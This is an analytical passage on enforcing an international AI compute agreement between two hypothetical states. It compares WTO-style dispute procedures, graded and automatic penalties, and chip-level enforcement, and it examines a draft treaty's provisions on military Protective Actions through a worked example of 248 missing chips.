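In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) points out that states must agree on terms before they can enforce them. If two states expect to deal with each other for decades, each has more reason to fear retaliation. But they will also live with the terms for decades, so each has more reason to hold out for better ones. Strict, lasting penalties could therefore delay an agreement. Fearon argues that this incentive to hold out explains the early Cold War arms race better than earlier theories of cooperation do.

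Enforcing sanctions can be harder than agreeing on them. They often fail after governments have agreed on them, because companies and some of those governments stop complying. The MIRI draft schedules review conferences every three years, which might make bargaining easier because a state could hope to revise terms it disliked. But a penalty that a state expects to renegotiate soon would also deter it less.

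The Chayeses' approach seems right for most failed logs and late register entries, where A may need help more than punishment. A hidden training run is closer to the cases that worry Downs and his co-authors. An agreement could treat the two kinds of case differently, which would also let A admit a fault without confessing to cheating.

### The WTO's rule against vetoes

Under the trade rules in force before 1995, either side in a dispute could veto the panel's report on it. Either side could also veto retaliation, and states used sanctions only once. Under the World Trade Organization (WTO), a report stands unless all members, including the winner, agree to reject it. If the loser neither drops the offending practice nor offers compensation, the winner receives permission to retaliate unless all members agree to refuse it. Downs and his co-authors believe that states would not have accepted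 the deeper trade commitments of the 1990s without these changes.

Losing states regained a veto through the appeals procedure. They could appeal to a standing body, and every WTO member had to approve appointments to it. The United States accused the body of exceeding its powers and blocked new appointments. By December 2019 the body had too few members to hear new appeals. A losing state could then stop a report from taking effect by filing an appeal that could not be heard. In 2020 the European Union, China and several others agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration instead.

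An AI agreement could avoid this by filling the appeal panel before any dispute arises and letting its members serve until their successors take office. If the panel did not decide within, say, 30 days, the original finding would stand.

The WTO's voting rule would not work in a council of only A and B. If a report stands unless both states object, B can always get it adopted, however weak the evidence, and if it needs both votes, A can always block it. A penalty between the two would therefore have to follow from a finding by the neutral body, without a vote by either government.

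### Automatic, graded and reversible penalties

Automatic penalties suit facts that inspectors can count. Inspectors can establish that 248 chips are missing without deciding why, so the agreement can attach a fixed penalty to that number. Deciding whether A trained a banned model takes more judgement, and probably requires a panel and an appeal. Automatic penalties also spare governments the embarrassment of voting against an ally, but they give A and B more reason to tamper with whatever triggers them.

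Graded penalties let governments respond to weak evidence of a breach. Baker and colleagues list steps of increasing severity: requests for clarification, focused investigations, more intrusive checks in a narrow area, temporary pauses of computing clusters, and partial penalties. If the only penalty is a heavy one, governments with weak evidence can only overreact or do nothing. But a government might decide that a breach is worth the lowest penalty, so repeated breaches should bring heavier ones.

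The penalty also has to fall on the party responsible. Baker and colleagues ask how to tell whether a cloud company or its customer is to blame, and whether the government supported them. They suggest requiring governments and cloud companies to report violations that they could reasonably be expected to notice. A government that promptly reported a company's secret run could then receive a much lighter penalty than one that didn't report it.

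Reversible penalties are easier to accept because later evidence may clear the accused party. Shutting down servers is reversible, unlike crushing chips. It would make sense to delay irreversible penalties until after any appeal.

States could apply penalties themselves or build them into the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests cancelling the digital licences that chips need to operate, or making chips shut down when they exceed a FLOP limit. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements in which such hardware enforces the rules with agreements in which it only verifies compliance. If it only verifies, other states would have to retaliate against a violator, probably by abandoning the limits too, which would make everyone less safe.

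If the chips themselves enforced penalties, a finding would be much more likely to lead to one. But whoever controlled the switch could cripple a rival's AI, and so could anyone who stole the codes. A and B are unlikely to accept this while chips have the security flaws described earlier.

Withholding future benefits is less dangerous. States that violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty can lose access to peaceful nuclear technology, and states that violate an AI agreement could lose the right to buy new chips. Chips last only a few years, so the loss would grow with time, though it would hurt less if the violator could make its own. The violator might also leave the agreement to escape the penalty, as North Korea tried to do when it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. The agreement should therefore say that penalties for earlier violations continue after a state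 withdraws.

### From extra monitoring to military force

Under Article XI of the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council can respond to a violation by requiring more monitoring or restrictions, making the violator give up AI hardware, calling for sanctions, or recommending "Protective Actions". These powers resemble those of the Chemical Weapons Convention's council, which can recommend sanctions and take serious cases to the United Nations. But the draft does not specify which violation leads to which response, so A could not tell in advance whether 248 missing chips would lead to an extra camera or the loss of its whole data centre. An article in War on the Rocks instead proposes that the states agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be.

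Since the Council needs consensus, A could also veto any of these penalties if it were one of the two founding members. Article VII contains a more useful rule, which requires no finding of guilt. If the technical body decides that it cannot adequately check what some chips are doing, A must switch them off, and inspectors or approved equipment must confirm that they stay off. This rule would still need protection from Council members' veto over the technical body's decisions.

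Article XII covers Protective Actions, which include seizing chips, destroying AI hardware by military force and sabotage by hacking. A state may act when it has credible evidence that someone is violating the agreement by developing superintelligence, or is about to. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the state should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions for stopping, and it may not use the action to seize territory or overthrow a government.

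Scher and colleagues say that the threat of force is central to their plan and has to deter even leaders who wrongly believe that superintelligence would benefit them. They argue that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty says, so an explicit article makes the threat clearer and leaves room for rules against its misuse. *The Closing Window* (2026) notes that leaders might be unwilling to use force, which would weaken deterrence, but replies that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably be worried enough to enforce the rules on others. This reply is more convincing for a strike on a small country than for one on a nuclear power that can strike back.

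The safeguards are weakest where A and B need them most. B would judge the credibility of its own evidence. It could also decide when the threat had ended, because under the draft the attacking state's own assessment is one accepted reason to stop. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but B could use its vote to block a finding against itself. Under the draft, A is also asked not to retaliate against a justified strike or treat it as a provocation, but A would be unlikely to comply if it considered the accusation false.

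**A disputed finding could therefore become grounds for an attack.** This happened under looser rules in 1998, when the United States bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that it linked to chemical weapons. Roberts notes that the United States apparently failed to persuade critics that the factory had made any. A mistaken strike on a data centre could lead to open conflict. *The Closing Window* warns that such conflict could prevent any coordination on AI and push both sides to develop it faster for military advantage.

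The missing chips would be a poor reason for a strike. Even with 8-bit arithmetic, 248 chips could perform only about 1.9 × 10^24 operations in a quarter, roughly half the amount used to train DeepSeek-R1, a model that anyone can download. Better algorithms might make a training run of that size more dangerous in future. On present evidence, B could call the missing chips a serious violation but would struggle to show that they were part of an attempt to build superintelligence.

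The agreement would be safer if it separated compliance findings from decisions to use force. It could state that a failed log, a missing chip or a refused visit is never by itself evidence for a Protective Action. Scher and colleagues are right that no text can stop a frightened government from attacking, but the agreement need not commit the attacked state in advance to accepting it.

### Two penalty schedules for the missing chips

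The inspectors found 9,680 of A's chips in place, and 248 of the missing ones remain unaccounted for. Under a heavy schedule, A switches off all 9,680 for a year, but only if governments vote that it carried out a banned run. Under a graded schedule, the penalty rises with the evidence, and the neutral body's findings trigger the early steps:

| Finding | Heavy schedule | Graded schedule |
|---|---|---|
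| 40 logs do not match their hashes | No penalty | A keeps extra copies and accepts more checks |
| 248 chips are missing | No penalty | A switches off ten chips for each missing one, or 2,480, for a year |
| A refuses a visit | No penalty | All chips at the site stay off until inspectors enter |
| A carried out a banned run | All 9,680 chips stay off for a year, after a vote | All 9,680 chips stay off for a year, after a panel decision and a chance to appeal |

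The smaller penalty is the better deterrent in this example. If A did hide a run, the combined chance of 14% gives an expected loss of about 1,400 chips for a year under the heavy schedule. Under the graded schedule, suppose B has a 95% chance of finding the missing chips, the finding is accepted 90% of the time, and the penalty then follows 90% of the time. The combined chance is 77%, so A can expect to lose about 1,900 chips for a year, even without any proof of a banned run.

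If the chips had three years of useful life left, confiscating them would triple the expected loss under the heavy schedule to over 4,000 chip-years. The heavy schedule would then be the stronger deterrent unless its combined chance fell below about 7%. If A had a veto, that chance would be close to zero.

The schedules also differ in how they affect an innocent A. Suppose that a contractor did lose the 248 chips. Under the heavy schedule, A would probably face no penalty, because inspectors cannot confirm a banned run, but a mistaken vote would shut down the whole data centre. Under the graded schedule, A would lose about a quarter of its remaining computing for a year without having cheated. It could reduce the penalty by finding the chips, since each one recovered would let it switch ten back on. The agreement could also require A to switch off two chips instead of ten for each missing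 chip it reported before an inspection. A would then switch off only 496 chips, which would give it a good reason to report early.

Both states could exploit the graded schedule. B's agents could steal a few of A's chips so that A had to shut down ten times as many, so A would need a chance to prove a theft. A might decide that a hidden model was worth the penalty. Using 248 hidden chips for a quarter gives A 62 chip-years of computing, about 1/31 of its expected loss. A loss that large should deter A from an ordinary commercial project, but perhaps not from one that it expected to bring lasting military superiority.

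Neither schedule removes a model that A has already trained. The neutral body could order A to delete it, but A could keep a copy on a single disk. The checks on inference would then matter more than the deletion order, because A would need many chips to use the model widely. If those chips were in a monitored data centre, the sampled answers would not match those of any approved model.
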